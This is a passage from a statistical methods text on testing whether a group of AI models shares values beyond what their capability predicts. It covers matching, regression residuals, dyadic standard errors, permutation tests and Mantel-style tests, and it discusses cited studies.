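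In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of one Mistral 7B model, each on a different constitution: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-ethical or subordinate to humans. Each copy's 1,000 training examples were built from the same prompts. The consequentialist copy became more utilitarian and the deontological copy less so, as intended. The subordinate copy was harder to interpret because it hedged so much. *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports a method that takes less compute, in which adding or subtracting one set of weight changes reverses how a model ranks values such as honesty and justice. An analyst would still have to test the copies from both studies on a common benchmark before treating them as matched.

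Equal exam scores can also hide damage from fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The models became accurate on those tasks, but some then answered safety questions with a single letter, and an automated judge often marked these meaningless replies as unsafe. In a value test with open-ended questions, the same damage could look like a change in values, so the analyst should read some of the answers as well as compare scores.

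The scoring method can also affect the comparison. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of one model that differed in the last stretch of pre-training. Which branch looked most sycophantic depended on whether the researchers scored the probabilities the model assigned to answers or the text it wrote. Such a difference should appear under more than one scoring method before it counts as a difference in values.

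These copies can't supply the baseline for a real fleet, because the researcher decides how far apart to push their values. Pushing them further apart lowers the baseline and makes any fleet look convergent, while their shared pre-training raises it. The copies are more useful for testing the method, since a good matching procedure should find excess similarity among copies trained towards the same values and none among copies trained towards unrelated ones. Few such models exist, though. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

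### Matching or regression

The main alternative is regression, which fits a curve to all the reference pairs and uses it to predict the fleet's similarity. Matching is preferable when the reference set includes many models with scores near the fleet's and nobody knows the shape of that curve. Suppose similarity rises steadily from 0.40 at a score of 40 to 0.70 at a score of 70, then levels off. A straight line fitted to reference models below 70 would predict 0.90 at a score of 90. A fleet with that score and a similarity of 0.80 would appear to be 0.10 below the baseline, when it is actually 0.10 above. An analyst using matching would have found no reference models near 90, and therefore no baseline.

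Regression makes better use of a small reference set whose scores are spread across the fleet's range, because it keeps models that lack a close partner. Stuart recommends using both methods, with matching to make the groups comparable and regression to remove the small differences that remain, as in the adjustment from 0.14 to 0.12 above. *Optimizing matching and analysis combinations for estimating causal effects* (Colson, Rudolph and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which a combination of this kind performed best. However, those simulations concerned individual people, and pairs of models that share members are not independent in the way people usually are.

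## Subtracting the similarity that capability predicts

Regression on capability can mean two procedures. Both subtract what capability predicts and use what is left, but they can produce opposite results for the same pair of models.

**Pair-level residualisation** starts from the similarities. Let S_ij be the value similarity of models i and j, and let C_ij be their pair capability, such as the mean of their benchmark scores. The analyst fits one line through all the pairs,

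S_ij = α + βC_ij + e_ij

and keeps the *residual similarity*, e_ij = S_ij − (α̂ + β̂C_ij), where the hats mark fitted values.

**Item-level residualisation** starts from the value vectors. Let v_ik be model i's score for outcome k, and let c_i be that model's own capability. The analyst fits a separate line for each outcome across the models,

v_ik = a_k + b_k c_i + u_ik

and then correlates what remains of the two vectors, R_ij = corr(u_i, u_j), over all the outcomes. With 500 outcomes this takes 1,000 coefficients, where the pair-level line takes two.

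Ecologists face a similar confusion. They can relate the environment of each site to the species that live there, or relate the differences between sites to the differences between their species. *Analyzing or explaining beta diversity* (2006) attributes most of the confusion to uncertainty about which variable each method is meant to explain. An online textbook chapter, *mantel test*, repeats the standard advice that tests on tables of distances should be used for questions about distances, not about the original variables. For AI models, the pair-level method explains how alike two models are, and the item-level method explains what each one prefers.

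### An example where they disagree

Suppose both kinds of line have already been fitted to a large reference set. Models J and K score 80 on the benchmark and model L scores 50. For four outcomes, the table shows the scores that the item-level lines predict and the models' actual scores.

| Outcome | Predicted at 80 | J | K | Predicted at 50 | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
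| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 4 | −3 | −2 | −4 | 1 | 2 |

Subtracting the predictions leaves (1, −1, −1, 1) for J and L, and (−1, 1, 1, −1) for K. Suppose also that the pair-level line predicts a similarity of 0.50 for a pair with a mean score of 80, and 0.35 for a pair with a mean score of 65.

| Pair | Similarity | Predicted | Pair-level residual | Item-level correlation |
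|---|---|---|---|---|
| J and K | 0.67 | 0.50 | +0.17 | −1 |
| J and L | 0.17 | 0.35 | −0.18 | +1 |
| K and L | −0.17 | 0.35 | −0.52 | −1 |

J and K are more alike than most pairs at their level, because both stay close to the typical ordering for a model that scores 80. But they depart from that ordering in opposite directions, so their item-level correlation is −1. J and L have quite different preferences, yet each departs from the typical ordering for its score in the same way.

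Both answers are valid. Someone worried that two companies' models will make the same choices would be more concerned about J and K, while someone looking for a common influence that capability doesn't account for, such as a shared source of training data, would be more interested in J and L.

Part of the disagreement arises because the pair-level line uses only the mean score. J and L are 30 points apart, and the typical orderings at 80 and 50 have zero correlation. A line that also used the gap between the scores would predict less similarity for J and L, which might make their residual positive.

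### What each procedure removes

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows a clear example of the trend in similarity that the pair-level line removes, though in legal knowledge rather than values. It grouped 15 models by how often they chose the same answer to 305 questions. The strongest models, which came from four developers, formed a tight cluster, and the two weakest joined last. Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet. Since the questions have right answers, strong models will agree simply by being right. With that trend removed, the pair-level residuals would show whether the two Claude models agree more than their scores predict.

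The item-level lines remove trends in what models prefer as they become more capable. If more capable models care more about animal welfare, the slope b_k for that outcome captures the change. The constant a_k captures the obvious part of the ordering, such as preferring money to debt. The remaining agreement resembles the distinctive agreement that psychologists look for, except that models are compared with a typical model of the same capability instead of an average person. The slopes are also worth reporting because they show which preferences change with capability.

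But the item-level lines don't remove noise, so steadier answers still produce a false trend. The analyst has to correct for the reliability of the residual vectors or check capability's effect on R_ij separately.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) follows the same order of work as the item-level method, cleaning each network's data before comparing networks. Two inputs that look alike will probably have similar internal representations in any network, which makes unrelated networks seem to agree. The method takes each network's table of similarities between inputs, K, and the corresponding table for the raw inputs, K⁰, and computes

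dK = K − α̂K⁰

with α̂ estimated by regression. It then compares the networks' cleaned tables. This assumes that the confounder's effect is linear and additive, as the item-level lines also do.

### Why a fleet can't supply its own baseline

Fitting the pair-level line to the fleet itself makes it impossible to find that the whole fleet has converged. The proof takes two lines. Least squares chooses α̂ and β̂ to minimise

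Q = Σ (S_ij − α − βC_ij)²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to α is zero:

−2 Σ (S_ij − α̂ − β̂C_ij) = −2 Σ e_ij = 0

The residuals average zero over the pairs in the fit, whatever the similarities were. If every pair became 0.2 more alike, α̂ would rise by 0.2 and no residual would change. The residuals can therefore show which pairs are unusually alike relative to the fleet, but not whether the fleet as a whole is unusually alike.

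Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives Σ C_ij e_ij = 0. The residuals therefore have no linear trend with capability, so they can't show that convergence is greater among stronger models. Dropping α doesn't solve this, because it forces the predicted similarity to be zero where the benchmark score is zero, and that zero point is arbitrary.

The four-model fleet from the matching example shows the problem. The table gives the residuals from two lines, one fitted to the fleet's own six pairs and the other to the six reference pairs.

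| Fleet pair | Mean score | Similarity | Residual, own line | Residual, reference line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 82 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| A and C | 80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| A and D | 78 | 0.74 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 78 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| B and D | 76 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| C and D | 74 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Mean | 78 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

This fleet has no excess similarity when measured against its own line. Its excess over the reference line is 0.12, the same as the adjusted figure from matching.

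*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* fits its regressions to the same model pairs they describe, so the residuals can identify an unusual pair but don't measure the general level of agreement. The intercept, 0.60 on the HELM leaderboard, captures that level. Kim and colleagues could compare it with the agreement expected if models picked randomly among the wrong answers, but value questions have no equivalent baseline.

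Brain researchers argued for years about a similar problem. They often subtract the "global signal", the average activity of the whole brain, from the activity at each point, and then look at which regions rise and fall together. In 2009 two papers reached opposite conclusions about whether to do this. Murphy and Fox, who had each co-written one of them, later wrote *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017) together. They agree that the subtraction makes the remaining associations average zero, so some will be negative even if none was before, but that it doesn't determine which regions end up with negative values. The same is true of item-level residuals fitted on a fleet, where the average is fixed in advance but the pattern around it can still be informative.

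### Predicting the fleet from reference models

The remedy is to estimate the line on the reference set alone and then apply it to the fleet:

excess = average over fleet pairs of [S_ij − (α̂_ref + β̂_ref C_ij)]

The fleet's pairs don't affect the coefficients, so their average residual need not be zero. Pooling the two sets in one regression hides part of the excess, because the fleet's pairs raise the fitted line. In the worked example, the fleet's average residual from a pooled line is 0.06, half of the excess. An analyst who wants to pool should add a term that marks the fleet's pairs. The coefficient on that term then estimates the excess, again 0.12.

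Nakayashiki and Watanabe set a useful precedent with their study of which sentences models select as important. They fixed their predictions in advance, so that the new results couldn't influence the standard, and tested them on four models released after they had finished the analysis. As predicted, none of the four scored above the human range in matching readers' choices. Their median overlap with the existing frontier models, beyond what sentence position and length would produce, was 22.4%.

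Item-level residuals need more care, because predictions from a small reference set contain errors that every fleet model inherits. If the reference models happen to underrate an outcome, the residuals of all the fleet models will be too high on that outcome, and they'll seem to share a preference. Suppose each model's own departures from the trend have a variance of 1 and are unrelated between models. If the error in the prediction has variance h, then two fleet models with the same score will have residuals that correlate at

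h / (1 + h)

With 14 reference models and a fleet at their average capability, h is 1/14 and the false correlation is 0.07. If the fleet is two standard deviations above that average, h is 5/14 and the false correlation is 0.26. An analyst can estimate the false correlation by leaving out two reference models at a time, fitting the lines to the rest, and correlating the residuals of the two left out. This estimate will be too low if the fleet's capability is further from the average than that of the omitted models.

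### Past the strongest reference model

A reference line fitted to weaker models has to be extrapolated to scores where nobody has checked it. The line in the example rises by 0.024 for each point of mean score. For a fleet pair with a mean of 93, it predicts a similarity of 1.01, but a correlation can't exceed 1. No pair at that level could show an excess, even if the two models were identical.

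The usual repair is to fit the line to a transformed correlation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

known as Fisher's z. It stretches the scale near 1, so that the prediction approaches 1 but never passes it. Refitted this way, the same six reference pairs predict 0.88 at a mean score of 93. If the fleet pair's actual similarity is 0.93, the straight line puts it 0.08 below the baseline and the transformed line puts it 0.05 above. Both lines fit the reference pairs well, so the data can't settle which is right at 93.

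The true ceiling is probably below 1, because noise limits how strongly two measured vectors can correlate, and models may level off short of complete agreement. A *spline* joins short curves at chosen scores, called knots, so it can fit this leveling off without a formula for the overall shape. But it has no data to fit past the last reference model, where the common "natural" kind continues as a straight line. It can also fit noise, and with ten reference models, a curve with three or four knots will mostly fit the quirks of individual models.

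Theory can supply a shape that needs less extrapolation. If capability raises similarity only by making answers steadier, the attenuation formula gives the curve directly:

predicted S_ij = r̂ × √(ρᵢρⱼ)

where ρᵢ and ρⱼ are the two models' reliabilities and r̂ is the average corrected similarity of the reference pairs. The analyst measures the fleet's reliabilities instead of guessing them from a benchmark. With r̂ = 0.7, two fleet models with reliabilities of 0.95 should correlate at about 0.67. This curve leaves out comprehension, however, so agreement that comes from understanding the questions better would count as excess.

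To choose between curves, the analyst can remove one reference model, refit, and see how well each curve predicts all of that model's pairs. Removing one pair at a time is too lenient, because other pairs that include its two members remain in the fit. The best test of extrapolation is to remove the strongest reference models and predict their pairs from the weaker ones. If that prediction misses by 0.10, a fleet excess of 0.10 beyond the reference range is weak evidence of real excess similarity. The analyst should estimate the excess separately for fleet pairs within the range, even if there are only a few.

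### Per-model effects

Some models agree with everybody. They may answer very steadily, or hold especially ordinary views. Others agree with nobody. Adding a term for each model captures this:

S_ij = α + βC_ij + g_i + g_j + e_ij

Here g_i is model i's general tendency to be similar to other models.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) shows how such a tendency can be mistaken for a link between two models. It searched the answers of 105 models in 96 categories for pairs that shared unusual answers more often than expected by chance. A simple null model flagged 259 of the 5,460 pairs. But some models habitually avoid the most common answer, and two such models will share some rare answers even if there is no connection between them. When the null model accounted for structure of this kind, it flagged none. According to the study, any single pair shares too few rare answers for the test to detect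 much, so this result isn't evidence that the pairs have nothing in common.

Per-model terms can also remove too much. If the analyst estimates a free value of g for every model and measures a pair's capability by its mean score, the analyst can't estimate β. The mean is half of one model's score plus half of the other's, so the g terms can reproduce it exactly. The analyst can still estimate the effects of features that can't be split into a sum of one term per model, such as the gap between the two scores or their product.

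The usual compromise is to treat the g's as random draws from a normal distribution, so that the capability term can still be estimated. Statisticians call these *crossed random effects*, because each observation belongs to two models. Researchers who compare people in pairs use them regularly. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood* correlated the brain activity of 67 participants, each of whom appears in 66 pairs. *Trait paranoia shapes inter-subject synchrony in brain activity* used 22 people, who form 231 pairs, and cites tests in which the method kept false positives at the intended rate.

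These terms also help to interpret an excess. In the worked example, fleet pairs average 0.76 and reference pairs 0.62. Suppose the analyst also computes the similarity of mixed pairs, with one model from each set. If per-model tendencies explain everything, mixed pairs should average halfway between, at 0.69. The fleet's models would then agree more with all models, not just with one another. If mixed pairs average only 0.55, the fleet's models have something in common that the reference models lack. (The reference models could also form a cluster of their own, which would lower the mixed average in the same way.)

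### Partial correlation

Researchers often want to know whether some other feature of a pair, such as how much training data the two models share, goes with similarity once capability is out of the way. Partial correlation answers this with a single number. The analyst regresses similarity on pair capability, regresses the other feature on pair capability, and correlates the two sets of residuals. A formula gives the same result from the three ordinary correlations:

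r_SY·C = (r_SY − r_SC r_YC) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_YC²))

where S is similarity, Y is the other feature and C is pair capability. If similarity correlates at 0.5 with shared data and at 0.6 with capability, and shared data correlates at 0.7 with capability, the partial correlation is only 0.14.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* used it to study language models as judges. Nine models marked the answers of up to 39 others as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. They tended to give higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models deserve higher marks and are also more similar to a capable judge, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, so accuracy explained a good part of the association but not all.

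*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models can have similar internal representations without being equally good at retrieving facts from a long text. It tested this on pairs drawn from three families of models with different architectures. By a criterion fixed in advance, the claim would have failed if pairs with more similar representations had significantly smaller gaps in retrieval. They had larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.48 across 74 pairs. The partial correlation, controlling for the pair's size (the geometric mean of the two parameter counts), was 0.30.

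Partial correlation has the same intercept problem because it works on residuals. Adding 0.2 to every pair's similarity changes none of the correlations in the formula, so the method can help explain why some pairs are more alike than others, but it can't establish that a fleet as a whole is more alike than capability predicts.

The reported p-value for the 0.30 correlation is 0.009, about what the standard formula gives for 74 independent observations. But the pairs are not independent, because they can share a model. For example, three families of four, five and six models would produce 74 cross-family pairs, with each model appearing in about ten.

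### Ninety-one pairs from fourteen models

A set of 14 models gives 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, but at most 14 independent units. If one model has unusual values, its similarity to each of the other 13 is lower, and ordinary regression treats these 13 low similarities as independent evidence.

*Dyadic Regression* (Graham, 2019) calls this *dyadic dependence* and illustrates it with trade. Japan's exports to Korea tend to move with its exports to the United States, because both depend on conditions in Japan. The dependence doesn't normally bias the fitted line, but it makes the standard errors too small, so chance patterns look significant too often.

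The size of the error is easy to work out for an average. Suppose each similarity is a constant plus one random effect for each of the two models and one for the pair, all with a variance of 1. Each similarity then has a variance of 3. Treating the 91 pairs as independent gives their average a variance of 3/91, or 0.033. The correct figure is

4/14 + 1/91 = 0.297

which is nine times as large, so the standard error should be three times as large. The 91 pairs carry about as much information about the average as 10 independent ones. If all the variation came from the models and none from the pairs, they would be worth only 7.

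Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, derived a standard error that allows for pairs sharing a member. An ordinary robust standard error uses each pair's squared residual. Theirs adds the product of the residuals for every two pairs that share a member. With 14 models, each pair shares a member with 24 of the other 90 pairs.

They tried it on a well-known study of military disputes between countries. They describe some of the corrected standard errors as an order of magnitude larger than those that ignore all dependence, but no ratio in their table exceeds 4.4. Much of the increase comes from allowing for repeated observations of the same two countries in different years. Also allowing for pairs that share a country raised the standard errors by a further 2% to 83%. With that further increase, the study's finding that joint membership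 of international organisations goes with fewer disputes was no longer significant.

The regressions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* treat each pair of models as one observation, and the paper mentions no adjustment for pairs that share a model. Its 349 Hugging Face models supply 60,726 pairs, and many of the standard errors round to 0.000. On HELM, the effect of each model's accuracy is about 42 times its standard error. If an adjustment tripled the standard errors, that ratio would fall to 14, which is still very unlikely to be chance. The ratio for having the same developer would fall from 4.8 to 1.6, which could easily be chance. The right multiplier may differ between the two effects, but the effect of accuracy is clearly the safer finding.

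The robust formula needs more models than most studies of values have. In simulations with 20 to 150 units, Aronow and colleagues found that it became reliable at about 50 to 100 units. Crossed random effects make better use of small samples, provided that the statistical model assumes the right shape for the curve. When the true relationship was even mildly curved and the statistical model assumed a straight line, the random-effects standard errors were substantially too small. The choice of method doesn't always matter, though. *Dyadic Person Similarity Predicts Similarity in Face Judgements* reached the same conclusion with ordinary regression and with crossed random effects.

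A *jackknife* avoids assumptions about the distribution of the random effects. The analyst removes one model along with all its pairs, recomputes the result, and repeats this for each of the N models. If θ̂ is the full result and θ̂₍₋ᵢ₎ is the result without model i, then each model gets a pseudovalue,

θᵢ* = Nθ̂ − (N − 1)θ̂₍₋ᵢ₎

and the standard error is the standard deviation of the pseudovalues divided by √N. *Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) uses this method to test whether two groups of animals or plants are genetically further apart than the distance between their habitats explains. It offers the jackknife as an alternative to the partial Mantel test, which shuffles one table of distances and recomputes the partial correlation. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) reviews evidence that such tests can produce too many false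 positives.

When the baseline comes from a reference set, the jackknife must also leave out each reference model in turn. If an excess of 0.12 is measured against a line fitted to four reference models, most of its uncertainty comes from which four were chosen, and measuring more fleet pairs wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

All these methods assume that two pairs with no model in common are independent. Aronow and colleagues warn that the standard errors will still be too small if an influence on one unit reaches another through a third. This is likely among language models. For example, a pair of GPT-4o and a Llama model has no model in common with a pair of GPT-5.1 and a Qwen model, but a change in how OpenAI trains its models could affect both pairs.

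## Permutation tests: what to shuffle

A permutation test needs no formula for the standard error. If the test shuffles labels between whole models, each model's similarities to the others move together in every shuffle, so the test accounts for the dependence between pairs that share a model.

The choice of labels determines which null model the test can reject:

| What the analyst shuffles | Null model | What rejecting it shows |
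|---|---|---|
| The outcomes in one model's value vector | The two vectors are unrelated | The models have something in common, possibly just common sense |
| Group labels or capability scores, across all models | Similarity has nothing to do with group or capability | Group or capability matters, or something that goes with it does |
| Group labels, among models of similar capability | Similarity depends on capability alone | The group is more alike than its capability predicts |

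The procedure is the same each time:

1. Compute a statistic T from the real data, such as the fleet's average similarity minus the reference set's.
2. Shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole analysis to get a new T.
3. Do this R times, and let r be the number of shuffles in which T is at least as large as the real value.
4. Report p = (r + 1)/(R + 1).

Adding 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. Without the added 1, a result that no shuffle matched would have a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. More shuffles also make the estimated p-value more precise. If the exact p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.007 with 999 shuffles and 0.002 with 9,999.

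A permutation test has to shuffle labels on the models or their answers, not on the similarities between them, because the similarities are correlated with one another and can't be shuffled as if they were independent. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) make this point in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, about a test of whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers. They shuffle the answers between the two prompts and recompute every similarity.

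In the matching example, the four fleet models have six similarities among themselves, and so do their four matches. Shuffling those 12 numbers gives a p-value of 0.003, because only 3 of the 924 ways of splitting them produce a gap as large as the real one of 0.14. That p-value overstates the evidence from eight models. Swapping labels between each fleet model and its match can't give a p-value below 0.0625.

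### Shuffling outcomes

Shuffling the outcomes in one model's vector keeps all its scores but attaches them to the wrong outcomes, which removes any relation to the other model's vector. With 500 outcomes, 95% of shuffles give a correlation below about 0.07. Any two models that share obvious preferences, such as preferring money to debt, will pass this test.

A restricted shuffle makes the test more demanding. The two models in the earlier example correlate at 0.39 only because both put the same fifth of the outcomes, the disasters, far below the rest. If the analyst shuffles disasters only among disasters and the other outcomes only among themselves, every shuffle keeps a correlation of about 0.39. The models' correlation can exceed this null only if they also agree about outcomes of the same kind. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need restricted shuffles, because their guarantees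 assume that any item could equally well have been matched with any other.

Their *null-calibrated similarity* turns the shuffles into a score. They combine the observed similarity with K shuffled ones, sort them, and take the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as a threshold τ. With 999 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is the 950th smallest of 1,000 values. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s_obs − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

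where s_max is the highest similarity possible, usually 1. The score is zero for anything that chance could easily produce, and 1 for a perfect match.

For value vectors, the effect depends on the length of the list. A correlation of 0.6 over 500 outcomes becomes 0.57. Over nine outcomes, τ is about 0.58, so the same correlation becomes 0.04, or zero with the stricter α of 0.01. The score therefore makes lists of different lengths easier to compare if everyone uses the same α.

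When Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to language and vision networks, the correlation between overall geometric similarity and the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for similarity based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Calibration removes only similarity that arises by chance, so a calibrated score doesn't estimate excess convergence.

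**Repeating the search.** When researchers report only the best match among all pairs of layers, they must run the same search on the shuffled data. Gröger and colleagues apply one shuffle to all the layers of a network, find the best match again, and compare the real maximum with the maxima from shuffled data. In their simulations, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the result.

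The same method works for an analyst who has tried four capability measures with three rules for pair capability. In each shuffle, the analyst computes all 12 estimates of the excess and keeps the largest. Comparing the largest estimate from the real data with the largest estimates from the shuffles gives a valid p-value, without the analyst having to work out how correlated the 12 estimates are.

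*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) applied this procedure to two new measures, the overlap in nearest neighbours and the overlap in minimum spanning trees. A network's minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items. The study compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, which gives 204 pairs, and repeated the search over layers in each of 500 shuffles. All 204 pairs were significant on both measures, after a correction that limits the share of false positives among the results declared significant.

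Fewer pairs passed when the measures also required distances to agree. At the strictest setting, 89.7% of pairs remained significant for neighbours and 40.2% for the spanning tree. You and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items go together, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on how far apart the items are.

Testing many pairs also requires more shuffles. With 500, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002, but if only one of 204 pairs were truly similar, it would need a p-value below 0.00025 to remain significant after the correction. No pair can pass with 500 shuffles unless at least nine reach the minimum. An analyst looking for one unusual pair among many models would need several thousand shuffles.

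**Mismatched questions.** Subtracting the average of the shuffled similarities, instead of a high percentile, gives a different kind of score. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) used such a score in *TokenPrint* to study which language models share an origin. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 prompts that test knowledge and recorded the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest as a continuation at a layer near the end of the network. The similarity of two lists is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one.

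Two models can share tokens just because they split text in the same way or favour common words. To measure this, Wu and colleagues compared one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt, using 200 mismatched pairs of prompts. The average overlap was 0.089 for models with the same tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) and 0.054 for models with different ones. Subtracting it from the real overlap gives what they call excess similarity:

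| Relationship between the models | Raw | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separately trained | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage group, different size | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

As the last row shows, this null removes little of the similarity between models. Two unrelated models that both know the capital of France will list many of the same tokens, and the mismatched prompts don't correct for that. The "excess" is therefore similarity beyond shared wording, not excess convergence. In a study of free-text answers about values, mismatched questions would have the same weakness as the different-prompts baseline in the Artificial Hivemind study.

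One of their results does separate similarity from capability. They followed two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on identical data. After 0.7% of training, the pair's excess similarity had already reached 0.25, when the correct answer was among the model's top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. The pair's similarity to an outside model, Qwen2.5-7B, stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 throughout training, so shared data can evidently make two models alike before either is very capable.

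### Shuffling labels across all models

To test whether models in the same group are more alike than models in different groups, the analyst shuffles the group labels and leaves each model's answers unchanged. Wu and colleagues did this with the lineage labels of their 32 models. In each of 10,000 shuffles, they recomputed the gap between average similarity within groups and between groups. The real gap was 10.2 standard deviations above the average shuffled gap, and the p-value was below 0.0001, about as small as 10,000 shuffles can give. Because each shuffle reassigned labels to whole models, the test did not treat the 496 pairs of models as independent.

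Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used the same kind of shuffle to compare models with people. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values. For instance, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily protects the patient from harm but overrides their wishes. Twelve language models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

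The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model and physician gave to four values: autonomy, the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. They converted each set of weights to a profile of shares that add up to 1, and measured a group's diversity as the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between its members' profiles. Diversity was 0.0998 for the models and 0.1135 for the physicians. They then pooled all 37 profiles and randomly relabelled 12 of them as models, 10,000 times. The difference in diversity was at least as large as the observed 0.0137 in 69% of the shuffles.

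A p-value of 0.69 doesn't show that the models are as diverse as the physicians. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.064 to 0.040. At one end the models are less than half as diverse as the physicians, and at the other they are about a third more diverse. Chandak and colleagues say the result doesn't establish equivalence. To show equal diversity, an analyst has to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to fit the whole interval inside that margin. With a margin of 0.02 in either direction, this would take roughly 80 models and 170 physicians, even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

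Whether a test rejects also depends on the statistic. Rauba and colleagues say that when their own test fails to reject, it shows no detectable difference on the chosen measure, which is weaker than showing that two sets of answers have the same distribution. In the clinical study, pairs of models made the same choice in 60% to 92% of cases, and pairs of physicians in 38% to 82%. The models therefore agreed more in their recommendations than the physicians did, although their estimated values were not significantly less diverse. Shuffling the same labels but using the agreement rate as the statistic could give a much smaller p-value.

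The estimated values also depended partly on who labelled the recommendations. When other physicians re-labelled which values each recommendation favours, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value. Errors of this size make it harder to detect a real difference between the groups.

The comparison has two further problems. First, the physicians answered each case once and the models ten times, so the physicians' profiles contain more noise, which makes them look more diverse. Using one randomly chosen answer per case from each model would remove this difference. Second, the shuffle tests whether all 37 profiles come from one population, which is a stronger claim than equal diversity. Four of the models gave autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% in the pooled physician profile. If the two groups are centred on different values, shuffling mixes them and makes the shuffled groups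 more spread out than either real group, so the p-value is no longer a valid test of equal diversity. Subtracting each group's average profile before shuffling would reduce this problem.

### The Mantel test and its relatives

An analyst can shuffle capability scores in the same way as group labels. Nathan Mantel published the method in 1967 to detect whether cases of a disease that are close together in space are also close in time. It compares two square tables. For language models, one table could hold the value similarity of every pair and the other the pair capability. The analyst correlates the entries of the two tables, then shuffles the models in one table, moving each model's row and column together, and recomputes the correlation.

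The shuffle moves rows and columns together, so it treats 14 models as 14 units, not as 91 separate pairs. Having very few models limits the test, though less severely than in the matched case. Four models can be put in 24 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.042.

A significant Mantel test shows that similarity is correlated with capability, but not that values converge. With enough models like those in the attenuation example, the test would reject the null even though every pair had the same true correlation.

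**The partial Mantel test**, which Peter Smouse, Jeffrey Long and Robert Sokal introduced in 1986, adds a third table. To test whether fleet membership is associated with similarity after allowing for capability, the analyst uses this table to mark which pairs consist of two fleet models. The statistic is the partial correlation between similarity and this marker, controlling for pair capability.

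Shuffling either the table of similarities or the table of fleet markers causes a problem. Shuffling the similarities breaks their link with fleet membership, as intended, but also their link with capability. Capability then has no effect on similarity in the shuffled data, whereas it does under the null model being tested. Shuffling the fleet marker breaks its link with capability, so if the real fleet is unusually capable, the shuffled fleets aren't comparable to it.

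**Multiple-regression quadratic assignment**, usually shortened to MRQAP, does the same job with regression and can handle several tables at once. (The name comes from an older optimisation problem that also involves rearranging the rows and columns of a table.) David Dekker, David Krackhardt and Tom Snijders proposed the version known as *double semi-partialling* in 2007. For a fleet and a reference set, it works like this:

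1. Regress similarity on pair capability, a marker for fleet pairs, and a marker for mixed pairs, which have one model from each set. Record the t-statistic of the fleet marker, which is its coefficient divided by its standard error.
2. Regress the fleet marker on the other two predictors and keep the table of residuals.
3. Shuffle the models in that residual table, moving rows and columns together.
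4. Regress similarity on the shuffled residuals and the two original predictors, and record the new t-statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and compute p as before.

The coefficient in step 1 estimates how much more alike fleet pairs are than reference pairs of the same capability. Shuffling keeps similarity and capability attached to the right models, so any effect of capability remains. It breaks only the link between similarity and the part of fleet membership that capability doesn't predict. The test uses the t-statistic instead of the coefficient because the precision of the estimate changes from one shuffle to the next.

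Later criticism focused on what shuffling destroys. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* traces many of the false positives to data with spatial patterns. If neighbouring places have similar climates and, for unrelated reasons, similar species, both tables contain clumps. Shuffling breaks up these clumps, so the shuffled correlations vary too little and the real one looks more unusual than it is.

Models in the same family are like neighbouring places. Three Qwen models may have similar benchmark scores and similar values without either similarity causing the other, and a free shuffle mixes them with Llamas and Gemmas. Double semi-partialling has the same problem because it also shuffles models individually. One option is to shuffle only within model families. Regression-based shuffling also needs the right curve, because any misfit can distort the fleet marker's coefficient. Simulated fleets can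 show how often each version of the test gives a false positive.

### Shuffling among equally capable models

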